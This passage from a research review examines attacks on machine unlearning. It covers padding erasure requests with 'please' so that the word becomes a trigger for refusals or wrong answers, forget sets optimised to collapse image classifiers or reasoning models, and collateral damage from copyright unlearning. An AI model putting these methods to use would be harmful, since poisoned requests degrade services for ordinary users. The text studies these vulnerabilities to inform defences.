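The effect on clean utility is less clear. On average, it rose by 0.021 across the six LLaMA settings and fell by 0.004 across the six Mistral settings. The rise is what we would expect from the count above if the absence of "please" had become a sign of retained material. That explanation may hold for LLaMA, but Ren and colleagues did not test it, and the Mistral results do not support it.

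### Prose passages and a cheaper form of training

TOFU has an obvious weakness as a test, because the models learned the material to be erased just before they unlearned it. The RWKU experiments avoid this. Ren and colleagues made the models unlearn one real celebrity, used text about a second as the retain set, and measured utility on questions about a third. They repeated this with five different sets of celebrities. (In the published results the rows for the attack carry the label "SU", which elsewhere stands for the authors' remedy, an extra training term. The percentages in the accompanying text match only if those rows are the attack.)

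They also repeated the 10 per cent TOFU experiment with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. This needs fewer computing resources than ordinary further training.

| Test | Clean utility, honest | Clean utility, attacked | Trigger utility, honest | Trigger utility, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, LLaMA, GD | 0.599 | 0.555 | 0.607 | 0.415 |
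| RWKU, LLaMA, NPO | 0.508 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.382 |
| RWKU, Mistral, GD | 0.610 | 0.559 | 0.589 | 0.289 |
| RWKU, Mistral, NPO | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.536 | 0.392 |
| TOFU with LoRA, GD | 0.728 | 0.546 | 0.737 | 0.093 |
| TOFU with LoRA, NPO | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.723 | 0.345 |
| TOFU with LoRA, IDK | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.655 | 0.379 |

The attack also worked on RWKU but did less damage. Trigger utility fell by 15 to 51 per cent, compared with 26 to 98 per cent on TOFU. The damage was greater with GD than with NPO on both models, which Ren and colleagues attribute to GD's more aggressive training. The difference between the benchmarks is harder to explain, because the RWKU tests used about half as many inserted words and a different trigger, text format and set of learning rates, any of which could be responsible.

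There is no sign that the prose format helped the attack, although in principle it should have, since the loss on plain text can also penalise "Then" as output. The comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks differ in so many other ways.

With LoRA, trigger utility under GD fell to 0.093. The same model scored 0.354 on the authors it was supposed to forget, about what a model that had never seen them would get, so it did much worse on polite questions about retained subjects than on the subject of the request. This attack would also have been easier to catch, because clean utility dropped from 0.728 to 0.546. With LoRA and IDK, polite phrasing alone lowered utility by 0.159 even after the honest request.

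On TOFU, the model forgot the unlearning target at about the same time as it got worse on prompts containing common words. Stopping training earlier would therefore protect performance on ordinary prompts mainly by leaving the request unfulfilled.

### Overridden answers

The attacked LLaMA still had its knowledge but failed to use it when "please" was present. Without the word, it answered the same questions at least as well as the honestly unlearned model, so lost knowledge cannot be the general explanation for a trigger utility near zero. This holds for GD, NPO and IDK.

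The methods differ in what happens to the answer. Besides ROUGE, Ren and colleagues measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer $a$ after question $q$, adjusted for the answer's length $|a|$:

$$P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

For this measurement, the model is given the correct answer instead of writing a reply, and its score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to each successive word. The paper also reports the truth ratio, where a higher score is supposed to mean a stronger preference for the correct answer over similar wrong ones. The scores below are for questions about retained authors with the trigger added, after unlearning 10 per cent of the authors. Each cell gives the score for the honest request first and the attack second.

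| Model and method | ROUGE-L recall | Probability of correct answer | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, GD | 0.480 → 0.187 | 0.642 → 0.235 | 0.961 → 0.740 |
| LLaMA, NPO | 0.541 → 0.188 | 0.723 → 0.064 | 0.968 → 0.826 |
| LLaMA, IDK | 0.552 → 0.313 | 0.855 → 0.800 | 0.976 → 0.975 |
| Mistral, GD | 0.804 → 0.141 | 0.892 → 0.200 | 0.937 → 0.588 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.872 → 0.026 | 0.936 → 0.041 | 0.964 → 0.869 |
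| Mistral, IDK | 0.806 → 0.463 | 0.969 → 0.930 | 0.965 → 0.962 |

Under IDK, ROUGE fell by more than 40 per cent on both models, while the probability of the correct answer fell by about 5 per cent. Refusals would produce this pattern. To refuse, the model only has to make "I" the most likely first word, and the rest of "I don't know" then follows. When the probability is measured, the model is given the correct first word and continues the correct answer almost as before.

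The size of the fall fits this account. For a forty-word answer, a drop in the geometric mean from 0.855 to 0.800 multiplies the probability of the whole answer by $(0.800/0.855)^{40}\approx0.07$. If the whole drop came from the first word, that word's probability would fall by a factor of about 14, for example from 0.9 to 0.06, which is easily enough for another word to become more likely.

NPO must have suppressed most of the answer rather than a single word. On Mistral the score fell from 0.936 to 0.041, a factor of about $10^{54}$ over forty words, and one word is unlikely to account for a drop that large. GD shows the same pattern to a lesser degree.

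A rough estimate of how often the trigger caused a refusal is also possible for IDK. LLaMA scored 0.029 on the forgotten authors in this setting, so take that as the score of a refusal. On retained authors, clean utility was 0.578 and trigger utility 0.313. The trigger then turned a share

$$\frac{0.578-0.313}{0.578-0.029}\approx0.48$$

of the model's usual replies into refusals. The same calculation gives 94 per cent for real authors and 86 per cent for facts about the world. The retained authors probably fared better because the model was trained on those very questions during unlearning. If so, the retained-author score understates the harm to everything else.

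The truth ratio suggests that even GD and NPO preserve some of the preference for correct answers when the trigger is present. Under NPO on Mistral it stayed at 0.869 although the probability of the correct answers had fallen sharply, so the wrong answers must have become less likely too. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the formula that Ren and colleagues print has the wrong answers in the numerator, which would make a high score bad, yet they describe a high score as good.

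Work on forgotten material supports the same conclusion. To find which words a model relied on, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, removed the words of a prompt one at a time and recorded how much less likely the model's answer became. On average across six unlearning methods, models relied on largely the same words as before unlearning in 70 per cent of the news questions they still answered correctly, but in only 35 per cent of those they now got wrong.

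They then added an instruction to focus on the original key words, without changing the model. On the news questions, this recovered 28 per cent of the lost answers after GD and 73 per cent after NPO with a retain loss, compared with 13 and 54 per cent for another way of probing the model. Nobody appears to have tried the same instruction on prompts that fail because of "please". Deleting the word is a simpler fix for those prompts, but users would have to know to do it.

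### Average harm across all prompts

How much the attack hurts a service overall depends on how many prompts contain the trigger. Let $q$ be that share. Write $C$ for clean utility and $T$ for trigger utility, with the subscript $h$ for the honestly unlearned model and $a$ for the attacked one. If prompts with the trigger are otherwise like the rest, the average loss from the attack is

$$\Delta(q) = (1-q)(C_h-C_a) + q\,(T_h-T_a)$$

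For LLaMA with GD at 10 per cent this becomes

$$\Delta(q) = (1-q)(0.702-0.752) + q\,(0.683-0.160) = -0.050+0.573\,q$$

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Honest model | Attacked model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.702 | 0.752 | −0.050 |
| 5% | 0.701 | 0.722 | −0.021 |
| 8.7% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.697 | 0.604 | 0.093 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.456 | 0.237 |
| 100% | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.523 |

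When fewer than about 9 per cent of prompts contain "please", the attacked model has the better average score. A provider who compared the two models on a representative sample, with "please" in 5 per cent of the prompts, would therefore prefer the attacked one. Yet its score on the prompts containing "please" would be three quarters lower than it would otherwise have been.

There is a break-even share in each of the eight settings where the attack raised clean utility, ranging from 0.5 per cent (LLaMA with GD at 5 per cent) to 14 per cent (LLaMA with NPO at 5 per cent). In the other four settings, any share does harm. These figures are uncertain because they depend on small differences in clean utility. If the gain for LLaMA with GD at 10 per cent were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the break-even share would be 5 per cent, and if the gain were 0.07, it would be 12 per cent.

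In these experiments, unlearning lowered LLaMA's clean utility from 0.940 to 0.702 even when the request was not padded. The attack adds a larger average loss than this only when the trigger appears in more than about half of all prompts. For a service whose users rarely type the trigger word, the decision to unlearn 10 per cent of the material with GD would affect average utility more than whether the request was padded.

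Ren and colleagues do not estimate $q$ for real users. An attacker who wanted a high $q$ would choose a more common word than "please", such as "what" or "the". But the retain set would also contain that word, which would weaken its link to the forget loss. If a word appeared in every forget question and in half of an equal number of retain questions, only two-thirds of the questions containing it would be forget questions. The damage must be greatest at some word frequency, but results for only two trigger words, on different benchmarks, are not enough to identify it.

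### Untested conditions and later studies

All of these scores come from short factual questions. Ren and colleagues did not test reasoning, programming or long conversations, and they did not measure fluency. A clumsy reply that restates the facts could score well on ROUGE, while a fluent refusal scores close to zero. Their models had seven and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. A larger model might separate "please" from the forgotten subject more easily, or it might learn the false link faster. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

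The forget sets were also unlike most documents that a person or publisher would submit. TOFU supplies separate questions, and the RWKU template adds one word to individual sentences. A contract or a novel contains thousands of common words in varied positions, each a small part of the context. With such a document, the damage might be weaker, or it might spread over many words at once. Similarly, a "please" at the start of a three-page prompt may have less effect than one in a single-line prompt.

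The experiments also lack a control for polite phrasing. The templates add "tell me", "explain" and "could you" along with "please", so the model may have learned to react to a polite opening rather than to the word itself. Testing "please" in unfamiliar positions, or replacing it with "kindly", would help settle this. Ren and colleagues note that they studied only unlearning by further training, so the question remains open for other approaches.

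No replication of the attack seems to have appeared by late 2026. Some later papers accept the result without rerunning the attack. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as one reason for a service not to accept forget sets from users at all. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also attacks language models through erasure requests, but it uses optimisation to choose or alter the forget data and measures damage on selected target examples, so its results are not evidence about common words.

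The best independent support comes from a study without an attacker. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The original model correctly identified L as the first repeated letter in the word "Challenger". After unlearning with any of five existing methods, including NPO and RMU, it gave a wrong answer or gibberish. Peleg and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, in which "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. The same imbalance is assumed for "please" in the count above.

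Peleg and colleagues also scored each model on questions that used terms from the forget set in unrelated contexts, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. NPO lowered accuracy on these questions from 70 to 58 per cent, but lowered accuracy on general knowledge only from 86 to 85. RMU lowered the first from 70 to 56 and the second from 86 to 84. GD damaged both, lowering the first from 70 to 42 and the second from 86 to 64. NPO and RMU had therefore accidentally turned a word from an honest request into a weak trigger.

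The form of a question had a similar effect. One group of questions copied the structure of the forget questions but asked about something else, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. NPO reduced accuracy on that group from 36 to 26 per cent, and GD reduced it to 6. This makes the missing control in the attack study more important, because a whole phrase such as "Could you please tell me" may act as the trigger. The comparison is looser than Ren and colleagues', since Peleg and colleagues compared different sets of questions instead of the same question with and without a word. "Challenger" is also more closely related to the forgotten subject than "please" is.

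Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that an attacker may not need to insert anything. They used Wikidata, a public database, to choose ordinary people, places and things whose internal representations in the model overlapped with those of a target, then requested that the ordinary ones be erased. In the most severe case, on LLaMA 3.1 with GA, the score for knowledge of the targets (demographic groups that no request had named) fell from 0.850 to 0.281. A second language model judged whether the answers were correct, which avoids the weaknesses of ROUGE.

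This attack aimed to damage chosen subjects and spare the rest, unlike an attack on everyone who types "please". Averaged over all settings, the selected requests lowered the score on the target subjects by 0.331 and on unrelated subjects by 0.082. In the control experiment, random requests of the same size lowered the score on the target subjects by only 0.052.

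## Attacks with mathematically optimised requests

Ren and colleagues chose "please" and "then" by judgement. An attacker who can measure how a model reacts could instead search for the forget set that does the most harm. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In some experiments, ten pictures were enough to ruin the model for every input. These results suggest how much damage a small request can do, though they are only indirect evidence about text.

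### Blended and shifted pictures

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, considered a cloud service that runs a classifier for its developer. The service doesn't hold the training data, so it has to unlearn from whatever pictures the user uploads. Like any ordinary customer, the user has black-box access, which here means submitting pictures and seeing the probability the model gives to each class, without knowing its parameters or design. The service unlearns by adjusting the parameters as if training had used random noise in place of the uploaded pictures, rather than by GA.

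Their first attack is the closest image equivalent of padding. The user takes pictures of airplanes that the model trained on and mixes each one, pixel by pixel, with a picture of a cat:

$$x' = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,x_b$$

Here $x$ is the airplane, $x_b$ is the cat and $\lambda$ is the cat's share. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With equal shares, unlearning 400 blended airplanes (a tenth of that class) lowered accuracy on cats by 1.4 percentage points more than unlearning the same pictures unaltered. With 2,000 airplanes, the difference was 8.1 points.

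The choice of cats seems to have been lucky. At a share of 0.3, blending 2,000 airplane images with cat images caused a loss of 2.8 points, while using birds, horses or ships instead caused a loss of at most 0.2. Blending had no measurable effect on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

The second attack did much more damage. It moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary, the point at which the predicted class changes. The user queries the model repeatedly to find small, hard-to-see changes to the pixels that lower its confidence in its prediction, and stops just before or just after the prediction changes. After an honest request to unlearn 400 airplane pictures, the model still classified 81.7 per cent of new airplane pictures correctly, compared with about 29.5 per cent after the altered request. With 2,000 altered pictures, the figure was about 2 per cent.

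Most of this harm was to the class that the user had submitted. With 400 pictures, overall accuracy fell by 5.8 points more than under an honest request. Airplanes are one of ten equal classes, so their 52-point drop accounts for 5.2 of those points. With 2,000 pictures, the overall drop was 12.3 points, and airplanes account for about 7 of them.

The attack's effect also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, it never lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.6 points. On STL-10, 200 pictures moved just across the boundary lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, but the same pictures lowered it by 0.7 points when they were stopped just short of the boundary.

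Hu and colleagues could also influence which errors the model made. They moved 2,000 airplane images towards the decision boundary with cats. Of the 878 test airplanes that the original model had recognised, the unlearned model then labelled 378 as cats, compared with five after an honest request.

### Searching for the worst request

Huang and colleagues studied GA and replaced the fixed recipe with a search for the pictures whose removal leaves the model with the greatest error. Their attacker starts with a few training pictures, runs the unlearning on them, and measures the resulting model's error on the retained data. The attacker then adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases that error, and repeats the cycle up to 5,000 times.

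An attacker with full access to the model (the white-box setting) can differentiate through the unlearning step to calculate the best direction in which to change the pixels. An attacker who can only query the model makes a small random change to the pixels, compares the resulting error with the error after the opposite change, and uses the difference to adjust the pixels. In a third setting, the attacker optimises the pictures on a separately trained classifier and then submits them to the real one.

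Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The figures below show the average loss of accuracy on the retained training data, in percentage points, compared with an honest request of the same size. Each average covers five randomly drawn sets of pictures, using the search settings that did the most harm for each set.

| Pictures in request | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, queries only | CIFAR-10, transferred | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, queries only |
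|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.7 | 39.0 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 27.0 | 29.4 | 79.6 | 59.5 |
| 50 | 91.9 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 96.7 | 26.4 |

Ten pictures are 0.02 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. An honest request of that size left accuracy at about 98 per cent, while the optimised one left it near 7 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Small requests were less dependable on ImageNet, where ten pictures lowered accuracy by 32 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27. The query-only attacker lowered it by 69 points. The full-access search evidently missed pictures that do more harm, so the full-access column is not an upper limit on the damage ten pictures can do.

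Larger requests did less damage in the query-only and transfer settings. Huang and colleagues explain the query-only results by the number of values the attack must adjust. Ten CIFAR-10 pictures contain 30,720 adjustable numbers and a hundred contain 307,200, and random nudges are a poor way to explore so many. They do not explain why larger requests also did less damage in the transfer setting.

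Huang and colleagues report in their abstract that the query-only attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.5 per cent, but the losses in their detailed results are too small to bring the model that low. The largest is 42 points when the search starts from training pictures and 67 points when it starts from random pixels. The attack also requires more access than "query-only" suggests. As they describe the search, the attacker needs the model's error *after* unlearning for every trial set of pictures. A search of 1,000 steps therefore requires at least 2,000 trial runs of the unlearning, which a service that processes each request once would not provide. Transfer is closer to what an outsider could do, because the trial runs take place on the attacker's own model.

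Unaltered pictures can also damage a model. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random selections of ten genuine training pictures and unlearned each selection with GA. A typical selection left an error of 3.8 per cent on the retained data, and the worst left 30.9 per cent. The attacker also doesn't need to know the exact algorithm. When Huang and colleagues optimised 20 pictures for one variant of GA and submitted them to another, the largest loss stayed above 91 points, even for variants with a retain term.

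### Why so few pictures were enough

In these GA experiments, unlearning consisted of a single update, because the algorithm made one pass over the forget set in batches of 128 and no request contained more than 100 pictures. With the optimiser that Huang and colleagues used, the update grows with the gradient, so a request with an unusually large gradient can change the model's weights a lot in that one step.

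The worked example with one word suggests how small changes to a picture could produce such a gradient. In that example, the push on a prediction was proportional to $1-p$. If the model classifies a training picture correctly with probability 0.99, the push is 0.01. If the attacker alters the picture until the model gives the submitted label a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99, about a hundred times as large. This account is an inference, supported by the work of Huang and colleagues. They suspect that slight changes to pixels cause larger changes in the gradients, and they found that the query-only search did more damage when it started from random pixels, which look nothing like training data, than when it started from genuine pictures. Kim and colleagues likewise attribute the broad damage from malicious requests to abnormal gradients and indiscriminate updates.

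The direction of the push matters as well as its size. Huang and colleagues proved this for a very simple classifier, which learns by adding up its $n$ training examples:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of length about 1, and its label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier labels a new example $x$ by the sign of $h\cdot x$. To unlearn an example, it subtracts $y_i x_i$ from $h$, which gives exactly the same classifier as retraining without that example.

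Now suppose the attacker submits $m$ examples and shifts each by a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$x_i' = x_i + \varepsilon\,y_i\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $\lVert h\rVert$ is the length of $h$. Besides the honest part, unlearning now subtracts an extra $\varepsilon m\,h/\lVert h\rVert$. Once $\varepsilon m$ is sufficiently larger than $\lVert h\rVert$, the remaining classifier points the opposite way and gets every retained example wrong. When the training examples are nearly unrelated to one another, $\lVert h\rVert$ is about $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples and shifts of 0.2, the reversal therefore needs roughly 500 requested examples, or 5 per cent of the data.

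Each shift is small, but they add up because they all point in the same direction. A stock phrase repeated throughout a padded request may work similarly, since each occurrence adds a similar shift. But Huang and colleagues warn that their proof gives no specific insight into neural networks, and nobody has shown that the shift from a phrase like "please tell me" is in a direction that a language model's general ability depends on.

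### Later attacks

Later attacks on classifiers mostly had more precise aims than general collapse. *Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who plants examples in the training data and later asks for some of them to be deleted. The attacker can pick a target after planting the examples, by choosing which ones to have deleted. This requires knowing the model's parameters and having contributed to its training, which is much more than someone needs to pad a request with common text. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes requests that distort a model's confidence but leave its predicted labels unchanged, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack.

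A large service would also process hostile requests together with ordinary ones. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) hypothesises that the ordinary requests may partly protect the model. In a single averaged update, ten hostile pictures in a batch of 128 would carry about 8 per cent of the weight. This may not be enough protection if the hostile pictures have large gradients.

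Chen and colleagues tested optimised requests on reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before a final answer. They mainly wanted to make a model reach a wrong answer through steps that still looked coherent. They worked mostly with short texts labelled as positive or negative, and targeted 20 inputs that the model classified correctly. To build a request, they either selected training examples to delete or added a string of 20 tokens to each example. When they unlearned 5 per cent of the data with GA, the added strings succeeded about three times as often as random ones. In a separate test, the attack damaged the written reasoning but left the final answers intact. Overlap with the original wording of the reasoning fell by about 40 per cent with a request covering 2 per cent of the data, and by about 70 per cent with one covering 10 per cent. Requests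 prepared on one reasoning model also worked on others. All of these results were measured on the chosen inputs, so they don't show that unlearning destroys reasoning in general.

### From pixels to words

Text is harder to optimise than pictures. An attacker can change a pixel imperceptibly, measure a slightly larger error, and continue in that direction. A word can only be replaced with another word, with no intermediate steps, and anyone who reads the request can see the change. Chen and colleagues used a search designed for discrete tokens, and nothing in their objective keeps the added string readable. Such searches often produce gibberish, which a human reviewer would probably question, whereas an added "please" would give the reviewer no reason for suspicion.

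An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing whole items without changing their wording. The worst selections of ten genuine pictures had already suggested this, and Li and colleagues attacked language models this way. For LLaMA, the average drop in the score for demographic groups grew from 0.117 with one chosen item per target to 0.417 with sixteen. For Qwen 2.5, another family of open models, the drop stopped growing after eight items and stayed below 0.14.

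Their attack also transferred between models. When they chose items with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and submitted them to a seven-billion-parameter one, scores on the targets fell by 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 when they chose items with the larger model itself. An outsider could therefore prepare a request on a related open model, as in the image experiments.

Li and colleagues wanted the harm to be selective, so they discarded items that overlapped with almost everything else in the model, reasoning that erasing them would degrade it broadly. An attacker who wanted general damage would presumably request those items first, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

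The image experiments are not a reliable guide to how large the losses would be in language models. Huang and colleagues left language models to future work, and their attack depended on a single update whose size grew with the gradient. Language models usually unlearn over many steps with AdamW, which rescales the gradient, so one a hundred times larger moves the parameters hardly any further on the first step. A few abnormal examples could still determine the direction of the whole batch's update, but attacks that rely on abnormal gradients are probably weaker against language models.

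The common-word attack seems to depend less on extreme gradients and more on repetition, since its effect took 10 to 20 steps to appear on TOFU. A provider that unlearned in one large step might therefore be less vulnerable to it, but would be more exposed to requests like those of Huang and colleagues.

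## Copyright requests whose text is widely shared

Unlike the attackers described so far, a publisher who asks a service to stop reproducing a song isn't trying to do harm. But the lyrics may already appear in hundreds of unrelated documents, and some of the wording may be older than the song. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested such requests with no attacker and no planted text, and some of their models still lost much of their ability to reason and do arithmetic.

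A publisher names a work to be unlearned, but an unlearning algorithm needs text to train on, so someone has to choose the text for the forget set. Jha and colleagues call this step forget set curation. Most research skips it because benchmarks such as TOFU supply the forget set.

### How a work's text spreads

Lines from Rick Astley's 1987 hit "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in many places besides lyrics sites. Jha and colleagues found them in a Python file on GitHub, in a newspaper report about a flash mob, and as filler text in a Stack Overflow answer. They also found the chorus in a food critic's description of a sandwich.

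To measure this spread, they calculated a work's coverage, the share of its words that lie in a run of text also found in a given corpus. For a work $w$ of $m$ words and a minimum run of $N$ words,

$$\mathrm{cov}_{\ge N}(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if word $j$ belongs to a run of at least $N$ words that occurs exactly in the corpus, and 0 otherwise. In a sample of the text used for the later training of OLMo 3, a family of open models, "Never Gonna Give You Up" had 94.2 per cent coverage for runs of five words and 56.4 per cent for runs of 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents.

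The 25-word figure is more informative, since a large corpus contains many five-word runs from almost any English text. One exact copy of the lyrics would have given 100 per cent at either length, so the corpus must hold the song in fragments or with different punctuation and line breaks. Even a changed capital letter breaks a match, so the search understates how much text is shared. It also can't show which documents a model learned the song from.

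New songs spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained all of its lyrics in matching 50-word passages, some of which appeared at least 10,000 times.

New songs can also borrow from old texts. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd has about 20 per cent coverage for runs of seven words in the OLMo sample, although the song came out after the text in that sample was collected. Jha and colleagues attribute the overlap to a poem from 1910. The song's closing lines, as Shazam lists them, begin "Death is nothing at all", a much-quoted passage from a May 1910 sermon by the Anglican priest Henry Scott Holland. A request to erase "Red Terror" would therefore include words that many other writers have quoted, even if nobody had padded it.

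Some lyrics can be predicted from the song's own earlier lines. LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-32B both predate The Weeknd's "Drive", yet each assigns high probability to parts of its chorus because the chorus repeats itself almost word for word. Training a model to unlearn those lines would penalise it for continuing an obvious pattern.

A provider can't avoid the problem by collecting only exact copies. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word. After they deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained again, the new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. Many of these had near-copies or shorter overlaps left in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting.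 When they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent. A provider therefore has a reason to widen the forget set, but doing so brings in more text from other people's reviews and forum posts.

Benchmark designers sometimes avoid shared text. *LUME* (2025) uses synthetic creative writing because the content of real books may also appear in documents that nobody wants to erase.

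### CleanSlate and its four forget sets

The benchmark that Jha and colleagues built, CleanSlate, contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 annual charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly out of copyright. The experimenters slide a window along each work, ten characters at a time. At each position they give the model 100 characters $x$ and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, $z$:

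$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

A passage counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001, meaning the model would reproduce it about once in a thousand attempts. A hundred characters are roughly 25 tokens, so each token needs a probability of about 0.76 on average.

Each request covered 50 works. The experimenters chose these separately for each of six models, from works with at least 5 per cent of their passages extractable, though only 38 works qualified for OLMo-3-7B. After unlearning, they measured how many extractable passages remained in the requested works and in all the others. They also asked factual questions about the works, since a model that no longer reproduces passages from *Harry Potter* should still answer correctly that Harry sleeps in a cupboard under the stairs.

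Six standard tests measured general ability. They cover difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), common sense (WinoGrande), reading comprehension (CoQA), programming (HumanEval+) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

There were four forget sets. Two came from searches with BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. One search covered a sample of pretraining text about subjects such as entertainment, literature and religion, and the other covered the OLMo sample mentioned above, which also contains instructions, computer code and written-out reasoning. The third set came from an exact-match search of the OLMo sample. The fourth consisted of the test passages themselves. No provider could normally build that set, but it shows what happens when the forget set contains exactly the text to be suppressed.

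The sets built by search contain a lot of unrelated text. BM25 returned segments of up to 2,000 characters, and the experimenters cut their 200-character examples from anywhere in them. The exact-match search kept the longest matches first but accepted any of 20 characters or more, so up to 90% of an example could be surrounding text. The experimenters applied the forget loss only to the second half of each example, so the first half could do harm only as context, like the "please" in the TOFU questions.

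The sets also differed in size. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the two keyword searches produced 2,901 and 6,350 examples, the exact-match search 5,787, and the test passages 8,513. Because the number of passes was fixed, a larger set meant more training steps. The search-built sets were capped at 128 examples per work, but the test-passage sets were not, which is how the one for OLMo-3-32B reached 67,323 examples. Windows also overlapped, so most words in the test-passage sets fell in the penalised half of about ten examples.

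Jha and colleagues tested SimNPO on all six models, and UNDIAL and RMU on three. SimNPO made one pass with a forget-loss weight of 0.125, while UNDIAL and RMU each made two passes with a weight of 1. The retain-loss weight was 1 throughout. The methods' losses have different scales, so the weights don't show which method trained harder, and any comparison between the methods also reflects their different settings.

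Every run used the same retain set, 1,646 rows from a collection of Wikipedia articles, and paired each forget example with one random row from it. Encyclopedia prose offers little direct protection to the model's knowledge of other songs or to its arithmetic.

### Losses in reasoning and arithmetic

With SimNPO and the test passages, LLaMA 3.1 8B's score fell 37.6 points on BBH, from 64.6 to 27.0, and 11.8 points on GSM8K. OLMo-3-7B's scores hardly changed on average. The table gives results for all six models, with changes in test scores in percentage points.

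| Model | Examples in forget set | Requested passages suppressed | Other works' passages suppressed | BBH | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8,513 | 100% | 100% | −37.6 | −11.8 | −10.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8,084 | 100% | 72% | −0.1 | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Nemotron-9B | 8,840 | 100% | 80% | −22.8 | −23.1 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,128 | 100% | 83% | −2.0 | −3.0 | −3.9 |
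| Gemma-3-12B | 27,936 | 96% | 85% | −29.4 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 67,323 | 100% | 97% | −3.3 | +3.2 | −0.9 |

Three of the six models lost more than 20 points on BBH. Forget set size doesn't explain the difference, since OLMo-3-32B trained on nearly eight times as many examples as LLaMA and lost 3.3 points. Both OLMo models lost little, which suggests that something in how developers train a model affects how much it loses, but the experiments don't identify what.

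The LLaMA result may also be unstable. When Jha and colleagues doubled the request to 100 works, LLaMA lost only 2.4 points on BBH and 1.5 on average, and unlearning still removed every requested passage. They report one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the 37.6 could depend heavily on the particular works or on chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because the losses on Gemma and Nemotron were large.

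Changing the method or the forget set changed the damage considerably. The next table averages the three models that received all three methods.

| Forget set | Method | Requested passages suppressed | Other works' passages suppressed | BBH | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −13.2 | −4.0 | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
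| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −15.0 | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| BM25, pretraining text | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining text | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.8 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining text | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −21.7 | −16.1 | −12.7 |
| BM25, OLMo sample | SimNPO | 6.8% | 20.1% | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| BM25, OLMo sample | UNDIAL | 92.9% | 86.5% | −10.9 | −3.0 | −5.3 |
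| BM25, OLMo sample | RMU | 37.4% | 48.2% | −32.1 | −18.1 | −20.5 |
| Exact match, OLMo sample | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Exact match, OLMo sample | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −4.1 | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Exact match, OLMo sample | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −28.5 | −17.6 | −17.6 |

On the test passages, UNDIAL left average ability intact while suppressing everything in the request. RMU did the most damage, with an average loss of up to 20.5 points. In that worst case, LLaMA lost 45.5 points, OLMo-3-7B 14.6 and Qwen3-8B 1.4.

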